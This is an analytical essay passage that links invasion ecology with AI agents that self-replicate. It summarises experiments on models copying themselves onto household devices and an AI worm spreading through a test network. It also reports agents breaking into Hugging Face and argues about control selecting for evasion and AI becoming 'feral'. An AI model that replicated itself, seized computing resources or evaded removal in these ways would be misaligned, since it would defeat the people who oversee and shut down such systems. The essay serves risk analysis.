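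Fridley and colleagues conclude that regions rich in native species are likely to gain many alien ones, but that losing natives from a particular spot makes it easier to invade. Delavaux and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible conclusion about trees in *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions*, using forest records from around the world. Human activity was the main predictor of whether a forest contained alien trees. In forests that did, the invasion tended to be less severe if the native trees were more varied in ancestry and traits. These findings are correlations, and the ecological patterns were weaker near shipping ports, where people may bring in so many trees that local resistance matters less.

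### Unused resources

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000) proposed a different way to explain invasibility in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*. Their theory concerns the resources that the resident plants leave over:

unused resources = supply − use

A place becomes easier to invade whenever the gap between the supply of resources and the residents' use of them grows. Suppose the soil in a meadow supplies 100 units of nitrogen a year and the resident plants take up 95, leaving five. If a fire kills half the plants and halves their uptake, just over 50 units are left. If a farmer instead adds 50 units of nitrogen as fertiliser, and the plants can at first take up only ten more, 45 units are left. In both cases, a newcomer can use the surplus until the resident plants grow enough to take it up.

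An unused resource allows an invasion only if seeds of a suitable species arrive before it is used up. The theory also implies that invasibility isn't a fixed property of a place. A species might fail to establish in a meadow for twenty years, then succeed after one wet spring. The theory doesn't predict a constant relationship between diversity and invasibility either, since a meadow with many species can still have unused resources after a fire.

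Davis and Pelsor tested the theory in *Experimental support for a resource-based mechanistic model of invasibility* (2001). They varied the water supply and the amount of competing vegetation in field plots sown with alien plants. A surplus lasting as little as a week greatly improved the alien plants' survival and cover, and the effect was still visible up to a year later. In an earlier experiment in English limestone grassland, Burke and Grime sowed species that did not already grow there, which did best in places with both disturbance and added nutrients.

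The theory works less well for poor soils. In Hawaii, Funk and Vitousek (2007) compared invasive plants with related natives in places where light, water or nutrients were scarce. The invaders generally used the scarce resource more efficiently, at least over short periods. Such a species can invade without a surplus because it needs less than its competitors.

### Invasional meltdown on Christmas Island

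Earlier invaders can also change how easy a place is for later ones to invade. *Positive interactions of nonindigenous species* (Simberloff and Von Holle, 1999) introduced the term "invasional meltdown" for a process in which alien species help one another invade, increasing each one's chance of surviving or having an ecological impact, and possibly the size of that impact.

The best-known example comes from Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Tens of millions of red land crabs lived in its rainforest and kept the forest floor open by eating seedlings and fallen leaves. The yellow crazy ant reached the island by accident in the early twentieth century and attracted little attention for decades. In 1989, researchers found the first supercolony, a dense population with many queens in which neighbouring nests do not fight. More supercolonies formed in the 1990s.

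The ants feed partly on honeydew, a sugary liquid that scale insects excrete as they suck sap from trees. The main scale insects are also alien. The ants protect them from enemies, so more ants lead to more scale insects, which supply more food for the ants. When people poisoned the ants in parts of the forest, the scale insects there almost disappeared within a year. Large numbers of scale insects can weaken and kill trees.

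The ants spray formic acid and have killed millions of crabs. Without crabs, seedlings grew thickly and fallen leaves piled up, as O'Dowd, Green and Lake described in *Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (2003). The crabs had also been eating another alien species, the giant African land snail. Green, O'Dowd and colleagues tracked the snail's spread across 750 sites over seven years in *Invasional meltdown* (2011). In their model, its chance of invading a site was 253 times higher inside an ant supercolony than in intact forest. Where people suppressed the ants and the crabs returned, snails rarely moved in, which is strong evidence that the loss of the crabs had let them in.

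It is unclear how common such cases are. In their original review, Simberloff and Von Holle found that alien species helped one another at least as often as they harmed one another, although researchers had seldom measured the effects on whole populations. Braga and colleagues (2018) found 150 studies of the hypothesis. Most supported it, but few of those that did dealt with whole communities or ecosystems. Kuebbing and Nuñez (2015), however, reviewed 201 interactions between alien plants and found that most were negative or neutral, and that removing a dominant alien plant sometimes let other alien plants increase.

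Part of the disagreement may come from which species researchers chose to study. Two plants usually compete for the same light and soil, whereas an ant and a scale insect need different things. Researchers are also more likely to write about striking cooperation than about two invaders that ignore each other. Cases of one alien species helping another are therefore well documented, but there is less documentation of a chain of invasions that keeps accelerating.

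### Spare computing power

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of unused nitrogen is idle computing power. A company has more of it after buying processors or finishing a large project. An agent could also take computing power from programs that are using it, but the owner would be more likely to notice, so idle capacity helps partly by making the agent harder to detect.

An invader needs access to spare capacity. A seed that lands in a forest gap can use the light there, but an AI agent that finds an idle computer may be unable to get into it. According to *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.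 The world's computing power grew enormously over the same period, so access has probably limited worms more than capacity has.

An agent with its own weights needs powerful processors and weak security, which are often in different places. Data centres have powerful processors but usually employ people to protect them. Household devices have very little computing power, though many are badly secured and nobody monitors them.

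### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether the second kind of habitat might be good enough. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered models that would carry their own weights and spread across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. The work had three main parts.

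Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* ("Artificial intelligence as a household virus") describes an experiment that pooled the power of 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The boxes had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, so none could hold the chosen model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, alone. Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. A model divided among many homes would also be fragile. If each of 15 boxes were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online only about 46% of the time, so the model would need spare copies of its parts.

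In another experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including small hobbyist boards but also Macs and data-centre chips, so the result shows adaptability across computers in general more than success on household devices. When the agent inherited notes from earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reported that advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference.

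The remaining experiment tested the whole replication sequence on eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the simulated devices could not hold it, and it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target instead of copying itself. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

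Anthropic did not demonstrate an autonomous worm, because the model that could complete the sequence was far too large for the devices, and the models small enough to run on them could not complete it reliably. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if that is right, matching it on a test where the devices were easy to get into would not show that a small model could get into real devices or sustain a population on them.

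Such a population would probably grow slowly. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing new devices to run a model would alone take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model. Zhou and Freeman expect the population to take days to double. Slow growth gives defenders time, but they would have to find the infected devices, and few people inspect the software on their television box.

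Household devices would offer only modest computing power in total. Kimwolf, an existing criminal botnet, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have no more computing power than about 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor. Each copy would have roughly 14 devices and about one three-thousandth of an H100's power. Household devices are therefore a large but very poor habitat, and they would favour models that need little memory, much as Hawaii's poor soils favoured plants that used scarce resources efficiently.

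Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat and suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated somewhat, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* ("AI could end up copying itself onto connected devices"). Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was worth studying but said its probability is unknown. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and its warning mainly concerns open ones. But it acknowledged the weakened security in its tests, and its figures for speed and power make the threat look less immediate than some of the headlines did.

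### Does varied software protect a network?

Many household devices share the same weakness. Some unbranded Android boxes, for example, leave the factory with the same debugging connection exposed, so an attacker who can get into one can get into many others. Computer scientists have long worried about such uniformity. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Dan Geer and six co-authors, warned that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, a single flaw could expose most of them at once.

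Software variety helps protect a network, much as Elton argued that species variety protects an ecological community, but the mechanism is different. Native plants keep invaders out by using up resources, whereas running several kinds of software on a network leaves as much spare computing power as running one. Variety helps because a flaw in one program is often absent from another, just as a disease that kills one variety of wheat may spare the others in a mixed field.

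As with repeated escapes of one agent, much depends on whether the machines tend to be vulnerable together or independently. Running a variety of software makes an attacker more likely to get into at least one machine on a network, but less likely to get into all of them. Suppose each kind of software has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If 20 machines all run the same software, there is a 5% chance that all of them are open to attack. If each runs something different and the flaws are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is open, but almost no chance that all of them are.

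A worm with one fixed method of attack would stop after the few machines it could enter. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the University of Cambridge, built a worm that used an AI agent to work out a new method for each machine, to test whether it would spread further. Their preprint *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a test network of 33 virtual machines, sealed off from the internet, that imitated a company's mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The agent used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor. It started with no information about the network and received no human help after that.

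In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent gained full control of an average of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues also report that the agent exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the agent correctly identified.

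Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. But copies could keep returning to difficult machines, and two independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most of the machines had no suitable processor, but this did not protect them. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their requests to a model running on a more powerful machine that the worm had already taken over. One powerful machine could therefore support copies on many weaker ones, and if it failed, the copies could switch to another. Anthropic's approach of dividing one model among household devices would be useful mainly where no powerful machine was within reach.

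The agent also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. Such warnings help defenders fix flaws but also show attackers what to try. Until owners install the fix, more machines are open to attack, much as more ground is open to seeds after a fire.

These results show that varied software did not stop this worm, but they don't show whether variety slowed it down, because the researchers did not run it on a uniform network for comparison. The network was also unusually open. Every target had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. An equivalent ecological experiment would plant seeds in 33 different soils after clearing each one. On a real network, the agent would have to get past well-protected machines to reach the vulnerable ones. Guan and colleagues say they tested how well the agent reasons about different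 weaknesses, not how well it finds rare targets or avoids detection.

Resistance might also come from the agents already on a network. Import AI compares the future internet to a complex ecology in which some agents find niches, and suggests that people may need to release defending agents, like white blood cells. These would protect a network roughly as the crabs protected the forest on Christmas Island, but they would also be a single point of failure if an invader learned to disable them.

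### Help from human criminals

Human criminals could supply agents with a resource, as the scale insects do for the crazy ants. Criminals already trade in access to other people's AI accounts. In *LLMjacking* (2024), the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud passwords to reach hosted language models, apparently to sell the access. Sysdig estimated that a victim could be billed up to $46,000 a day. Microsoft later sued a group, alleging that it had used exposed customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service and resold the access.

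Neither case involved an agent that copied itself. But an agent that moves only its instructions and memory needs an account with a company that hosts a model, and a market in stolen accounts would save it from stealing one itself. The agent would benefit even if the sellers never knew what their customer was. If agents also paid for access, with stolen money for instance, criminals would have a reason to steal more accounts. The relationship would then be more like the one between the ants and the scale insects, in which each helps the other increase. But stolen accounts are unreliable, because the owner may cancel one as soon as an unusual bill arrives.

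Criminals might also help an agent without selling anything. Malware often switches off the security software on a machine it infects, which could leave the machine open to an agent that arrives later, as the ants left the forest open to snails. A botnet operator might instead keep an agent out. Mirai, a botnet that infected cameras and home routers in 2016, removed rival malware from the devices it took over and closed some of the routes competitors could use to get in.

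Which of these effects dominates probably depends on whether the agent and the other intruder need the same resource. Kimwolf's operators used people's television boxes largely to pass on internet traffic, which takes little processing power, so an agent and that botnet might share a box without interfering with each other. Criminals who use stolen machines to generate cryptocurrency need the processor, so they would have good reason to remove an agent.

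## Rapid evolution after arrival

An introduced population can evolve to suit its new environment, sometimes within a few decades. A poor invader may become a better one, and a species that people could once control may become harder to kill.

Evolution by natural selection has three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must vary, their offspring must inherit some of the variation, and the inherited differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Breeders predict the result with a simple equation:

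R = h² × S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the individuals that breed and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that passes to their offspring, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If the toads that breed have legs 2 mm longer than average and h² is 0.3, the next generation's legs will be about 0.6 mm longer. If those toads had long legs only because they ate well when young, h² is zero and the average stays the same, however strong the selection.

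### How quickly invaders change

To find out whether a difference is inherited, researchers raise animals or plants from several places under the same conditions. Huey and colleagues did this with the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura*, which reached the Americas around 1980. In Europe, flies from further north have longer wings. In 2000, the team reported that North American flies had evolved almost the same pattern in about two decades, though a different part of the wing had lengthened.

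Colautti and Barrett (2013) studied purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant that has spread through eastern North America. Northern plants had evolved to flower earlier, which raised their reproductive success in the north by at least as much as other researchers attribute to escaping natural enemies. But early-flowering plants are smaller, and in the south their reproductive success fell to about a third. A population that adapts to one place can therefore become less suited to another.

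The best-known case is the cane toad in Australia. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that its advance sped up from about 15 to 60 km per year over 80 years. Toads at the front travel faster and further than those in long-settled areas, and their offspring inherit these traits. In 2006, Phillips and colleagues linked the acceleration to longer legs, which they found in the toads that arrived first. But *It is lonely at the front* later reported that legs became shorter relative to the body over much of the invasion and longer again only near the front. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator but may be poorly suited to steady travel.

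There is stronger evidence that the toads' movement has evolved. In *The accelerating anuran*, researchers filmed toads hopping and found that those from the front moved differently from those from settled areas, even when both had grown up in captivity under the same conditions.

### Sorting at the front

Fast toads can become concentrated at an advancing front even if they leave no more offspring than slow ones. The toads that travel furthest reach new ground first, so they mostly mate with one another. Their young inherit a tendency to travel from both parents, and those that go furthest form the next front. Biologists call this spatial sorting, as distinct from natural selection, which favours toads that leave more offspring.

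Sorting changes where the genes for fast travel are, while selection changes how common they are in the whole population. The two can happen together, because the first toads to arrive may find more food and so breed more. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed sorting, but most field evidence is less direct. Evolution may not explain all of the toads' acceleration, because a front also moves faster where conditions let the population grow faster.

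### The genetic paradox

A few founders carry only part of their home population's genetic variation, and their descendants may have to mate with relatives. Such a population should adapt poorly, yet many invaders do well. Biologists call this the genetic paradox of invasion. *Surviving the Squeeze* (2026), following a review by Estoup and colleagues, divides it into three parts: the population loses diversity, it persists and spreads anyway, and it adapts despite seeming to have too little variation. The paradox is real only if all three are true.

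Often the population has not lost much. Heterozygosity, a common measure of diversity, is the chance that two copies of a gene drawn from the population differ. After one generation at a population size of N, the share of heterozygosity that remains is

1 − 1/(2N)

Ten founders keep 95% of the source population's heterozygosity, a standard measure of genetic variation, and even two keep 75%. A population that stayed at ten animals for ten generations would keep only about 60%. Rare variants are much easier to lose. If a variant makes up 1% of the gene copies in the source population, there is an 82% chance that none of ten founders carries it.

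Many invasions also start with more founders than people assume. The tree bumblebee has spread rapidly in the United Kingdom, but *No severe genetic bottleneck in a rapidly range-expanding bumblebee pollinator* found fairly high genetic diversity, which suggests that bees kept arriving from the continent. In other cases, the loss of diversity may matter less than it seems. *Genetic Diversity and Thermal Performance in Invasive and Native Populations* points out that studies often measure this loss in a few stretches of DNA that probably don't affect survival.

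In *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load*, Zayed, Constantin and Packer (2007) studied a solitary bee that reached North America from Europe with very few founders. The bee has so little variety in its sex-determining gene that 30% of the eggs that should become females become sterile males instead. It invaded anyway, so a population can evidently carry a heavy genetic burden if it has enough food and space to keep growing.

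Clones are an extreme case because they begin with almost no genetic variation. According to *Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion*, clonal species are more than four times as common among invertebrate pests as their overall numbers would predict. They need no mates, and a clone that tolerates many conditions may not have to evolve at all. Clones are the most relevant case for AI agents, which could begin as identical copies of one very adaptable model.

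### Trading defence for growth

Plants put resources into defences such as poisons and tough leaves. In 1995, Blossey and Nötzold proposed that a plant introduced to a place without its natural enemies will evolve to put less into defence and more into growth, making it a stronger competitor. They found that purple loosestrife from North America grew larger than purple loosestrife from Europe under the same conditions.

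Later tests have given mixed results. Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey (2013) pooled the experiments and found that introduced plants had often evolved, but not as the hypothesis predicts. Without competitors, they grew larger than plants from the native range, but overall they were neither less well defended nor better at competing. This may be because plants rarely escape all their enemies, so they still need defences against the generalists in their new range.

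### When control selects for resistance

Trying to remove an invader also affects how it evolves. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this to AI systems that can vary and reproduce. They argue that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and pests to pesticides.

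Suppose 100 rats in a population of a million are resistant to a poison, and each round of poisoning kills 10% of the resistant rats and 90% of the others. After five rounds with no breeding in between, about 59 resistant rats and 10 ordinary ones remain. The poison has removed more than 99.99% of the rats, but the survivors' offspring will mostly be resistant.

Similarly, rats evolved resistance to warfarin, which people began using against them around 1950. By 1958, a farm in Scotland had resistant brown rats. Manufacturers developed stronger poisons of the same type, and some rats are now resistant to some of those too.

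Imperfect control selects for resistance only when survivors owe their survival to something they can pass on. Rats can survive poisoning because no bait landed near them. Their offspring inherit no advantage from that, so the next round should work just as well if the bait reaches them.

Control does not have to be perfect to eliminate a population. Vaccination against smallpox never reached everyone, yet it stopped transmission before any strain evolved to evade the vaccine. In 2001, helicopters spread poisoned bait over New Zealand's Campbell Island in a single winter campaign, and the rats died out before they could evolve resistance.

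The chance that resistance arises depends on how many new individuals appear before the population dies out, because each one could be resistant. Suppose a thousand rogue AI agents are running, and each adds an average of 0.9 new agents before someone removes it. The population will die out after adding about 9,000 more agents. If one new agent in 100,000 can evade the defences, the chance that at least one such agent will appear is about 9%. If each agent adds only 0.5 new agents, the population adds about 1,000 in total and the chance falls to about 1%. Stronger control therefore makes resistance less likely to arise, even though it gives any resistant agents a larger advantage over the rest.

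Defenders can also plan for evolution. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews ways to design treatments that suppress the evolution of escape. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes a proposal to give antibiotics in a particular order so that bacteria are less likely to become resistant. Another method is to use several defences at once. If one agent in 100,000 can evade the first defence, one in 100,000 can evade the second, and the two abilities are independent, only one in 10 billion can evade both. A single skill that defeats both defences would remove most of that benefit.

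The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to remove them would select for evasion. He expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, instead of a disaster. But malware has changed mainly because people keep rewriting it, so its history is good evidence of how defenders cope with human programmers but weaker evidence of how they would cope with programs that rewrite themselves.

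Penalties could also select for the wrong behaviour while people still control which systems they deploy. In the theoretical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Stronger penalties can favour systems that merely appear compliant or that escape control.

### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

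Exact copies of a model's weights do not vary, so natural selection cannot favour some over others. Some copies can still succeed where others fail, because a model's output is partly random. The smaller Qwen model copied itself in a third of its runs, but the agents that succeeded were no better than those that failed, so their offspring would have had no advantage. Heritability, h² in the breeder's equation, was zero. Identical agents might still invade, as clones do, but natural selection would not improve them.

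Other parts of an agent can vary. An agent might rewrite its instructions, build a new tool or save notes about what worked, and then pass these to its copies. A toad that learns a good route cannot pass it on in its genes. In Anthropic's hardware experiment, agents that inherited notes from earlier attempts succeeded more often than those that started without them. An agent that retrained its model could also pass on the changed weights, although retraining takes far more computing power than editing a file. But when the offspring is a different model, as with the Claude agents that installed Qwen, selection cannot build on what made the parent successful.

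Useful changes can spread without being inherited from a parent. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find code it needs and add it to itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared files through a message board, so a discovery by one could reach hundreds that were not descended from it.

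Agents that can learn and generate variants of themselves could adapt much faster than selection alone would allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. Under selection alone, members that already behave in the best way can take arbitrarily long to become common if they start out rare. Populations adapt faster if members can learn and pass on what they learn, and faster still if they can also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. This ranking holds when learning is effective enough. If agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, searching harder takes them towards the wrong behaviour sooner.

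Spatial sorting would probably add little to ordinary selection among self-replicating agents. A toad can travel without breeding, but an agent that copies itself to a new machine spreads and reproduces in the same step. Agents that reach new machines faster therefore leave more copies, so ordinary selection already favors them.

No experiment has yet shown better variants taking over a population of self-replicating agents. Guan and colleagues' worm reached seven generations, but no defenders were removing copies, so the test did not favour copies that were good at hiding. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) acknowledge that the self-replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They argue that it could still lead to uncontrolled evolution, and that waiting for clear evidence would be reckless when the possible harm is so great.

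### Measuring the capacity to evolve

If evolution is the danger, testing how capable a single model is will not be enough. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether the whole system around a model could evolve. They would check five properties:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools, code or weights can persist and pass to later versions
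- whether it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or retraining itself
- whether anything favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud services

The first four closely match the conditions for natural selection. The fifth affects where the system could find resources and how much harm it could do.

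Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which show how each version's instructions, memory, tools and model changes descend from earlier ones. Their rules for release would bar an agent from obtaining cloud computing power by itself or deploying itself without supervision, and would require that developers be able to revoke each variant. Developers would also have to test in advance that the agent could be shut down, including under unfamiliar conditions.

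These precautions are sensible, but Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds and mostly provide a checklist, without saying how much variation or inheritance would make a system dangerous. A coding assistant with a saved memory and internet access already has some of the five properties, and developers regularly replace older versions with ones that score better on tests. A regulator would need to know how strongly the properties work together, for example whether an agent's notes make its copies better at replicating.

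*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) comes closer to this by proposing to measure how risk changes between versions, along lines of descent and across whole populations. It also distinguishes the rate of harmful incidents from their total number. If a population grows tenfold and causes ten times as many incidents, its members have not necessarily become more dangerous.

All these measurements depend on access to the agents. A developer can keep lineage records for the systems it runs, but nobody would keep them for a rogue population. Revoking a variant would also have no effect on a server that never checks whether the variant is still authorised. Investigators would have to reconstruct the lineage from captured copies, much as biologists compare the DNA of invaders to work out where they came from. Those copies might be a misleading sample, because the agents best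 at avoiding capture would be missing.

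## Feral animals and the question of whether AI is domesticated

Some of the most widespread invaders, including pigs, goats and cats, descend from animals that people had changed by breeding. AI systems are also products of human choices, so biologists and philosophers have begun to argue about whether AI is domesticated and what would happen if it became feral.

### Wild, tame, domesticated and feral

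A tame animal is an individual that tolerates people. A hand-reared wolf may be tame, but it is not domesticated, because a domesticated animal belongs to a population that people have changed over generations by controlling its breeding. Domesticated animals are not always tame, and the Spanish fighting bull is an example. A feral population descends mainly from domesticated ancestors but lives and breeds without human control. A wild population has no domesticated past, so an AI system could become feral but never wild.

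The boundaries between domesticated, feral and wild animals are blurred. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by whether humans control reproduction, so they count house cats as only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Biologists disagree about whether a feral population can ever become wild again. One argued that Japanese quail living free in Hawaii could count as wild after enough generations. *Going Wild in the City* rejects this, partly because the birds probably lost genetic variation during domestication.

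### What feral animals keep and lose

Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) review the evidence in *Getting Back to Nature* and conclude that becoming feral is not simply domestication in reverse. Darwin had also doubted the belief, held by many early naturalists, that feral animals always return to the form of their wild ancestors.

Many domesticated animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and most studies have found that feral populations do not regain the lost volume. The dingo is an exception. It has lived free in Australia for at least 3,000 years, and its brain is larger than that of a domestic dog of similar size. This may mean that brains take thousands of years to recover, but dog breeds vary so much that the comparison is difficult. Biologists also disagree about how thoroughly people had domesticated the dingo's ancestors, so its brain may have had less volume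 to regain.

Other changes are faster. People released pigs on the Galápagos Islands about a century ago, and the relative sizes of the pigs' brain regions have since shifted, partly towards the wild pattern. Yet feral pigs on Pacific islands often still have the coat colours of farm pigs, perhaps because these colours make little difference there or even help the pigs.

The feral chickens of Kauai, in Hawaii, have mixed ancestry. Polynesians carried red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, across the Pacific, and centuries later their descendants interbred with chickens that Europeans had brought. A Kauai chicken that looks or behaves like a junglefowl may therefore have inherited the trait from junglefowl instead of evolving it again. Feral roosters are more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. But even after many generations in the wild, feral chickens carry gut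 bacteria with some resistance to the antibiotics that farmers use.

A kitten that has no contact with people in its first weeks usually grows up afraid of them, so cats can lose their tameness in a single generation without becoming wildcats. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories*, a paper on island cats, notes that feral populations rarely return completely to an ancestral form, and that when an old trait does reappear, different genes may be responsible for it.

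Rice shows how this can happen. Wild rice drops its seeds when they ripen, but farmers bred rice that holds on to them until harvest. Weedy rice, which descends from the crop, drops its seeds again. In the United States, two groups of weedy rice regained this ability independently, through changes in different parts of the genome. In Southeast Asia, weedy rice regained it at least partly by interbreeding with wild rice.

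Gering and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in most of this evidence. Researchers have often compared feral animals with whatever domestic relatives were available rather than with the population they came from, so some of the differences may predate the escape.

### Why some domesticated species cannot live without people

A domesticated species can become feral only if it can feed, breed and spread without help. Pigs eat almost anything and have large litters, and a well-fed house cat can still hunt. But maize can barely spread its own seeds, because they stay attached to a cob inside a tight husk, and commercial turkeys have become so heavy that farmers have to inseminate them artificially. Dependence on people does far more than docility to stop maize and turkeys from becoming feral.

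Some traits that farmers want also make a species a better invader. Gering and colleagues suspect that genes selected for fast growth or large litters often help feral populations, especially as they establish themselves and expand. People have also deliberately released many farm animals, giving them repeated chances to go feral.

When domesticated organisms breed with wild relatives, it can help or hurt their offspring. In California, crop radish crossed with a wild species to produce a hybrid that has displaced both parents. But when farmed fish breed with wild ones, the offspring often do worse than wild fish.

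An AI agent that relies on a company's hosted model depends on people somewhat as maize does, while one that carries its own weights is closer to a pig, which can live without them. A developer could therefore make a system less likely to become feral by keeping it dependent on people, whatever its temperament. That dependence can be lost, however, as weedy rice shows.

### Does competition already select for selfish AI?

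Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish. His first premise is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will weaken safety measures and adopt whatever works best. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions, for instance, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them mate sooner with the mothers and leave more cubs of their own.

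Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, and others telling theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and rivals will copy it. Even if some developers build agents that care about people, less scrupulous agents will outcompete them. He argues that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without copying themselves, because it is enough for developers to imitate them.

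He defines selfishness broadly, as any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. A market could favour that kind of selfishness, but that doesn't mean the same systems would deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion that they would therefore become selfish. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses who breeds, tends to produce selfish animals, but under domestication the result depends on what the breeder wants. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. Yet many breeds have become gentle because people often kill dogs that attack humans or refuse to breed from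 them. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it does not show that people will choose well. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". The company in Hendrycks's example, which prefers an agent that can break the law without getting caught, is also a breeder, and its preference could do as much harm as blind selection.

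### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their breeder scenario, people set the standards for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone directing it. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an early example of the ecosystem scenario, although its programs stayed inside the simulation. Parasitic programs evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

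But the researchers think the comparison with livestock is too reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers have selected for traits that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction, whereas developers will select AI for intelligence. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping, but making an AI system more intelligent may make it better at deceiving the people who are supposed to control it, and they could lose control as a result.

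The first half of that argument is too simple. People have bred bulls and cockerels to fight, which makes them harder to handle, and genes for large litters can make escaped pigs harder to control. But the owner of a fighting bull still decides whether it breeds. Breeding has sometimes made livestock more dangerous or better able to live without people, but it has rarely made breeders lose control of the animals they keep.

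The long record of controllable livestock also provides little evidence about breeding for intelligence. Domesticated animals generally have smaller brains than their wild ancestors, and no farmer has tried to breed an animal as clever as a person. The record therefore can't rule out or confirm the problem that Müller and colleagues describe.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since developers have improved them for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands on other people's computers. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant, because OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems while OpenAI still controlled which models it trained and released. As with fighting dogs, control over how AI reproduces does not guarantee control over how it behaves.

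### Many breeders or none

Müller and colleagues also object that the spread of open models looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Anyone can copy and modify these models cheaply, and hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for docility, later users may select for the ability to get past filters or for skill at hacking.

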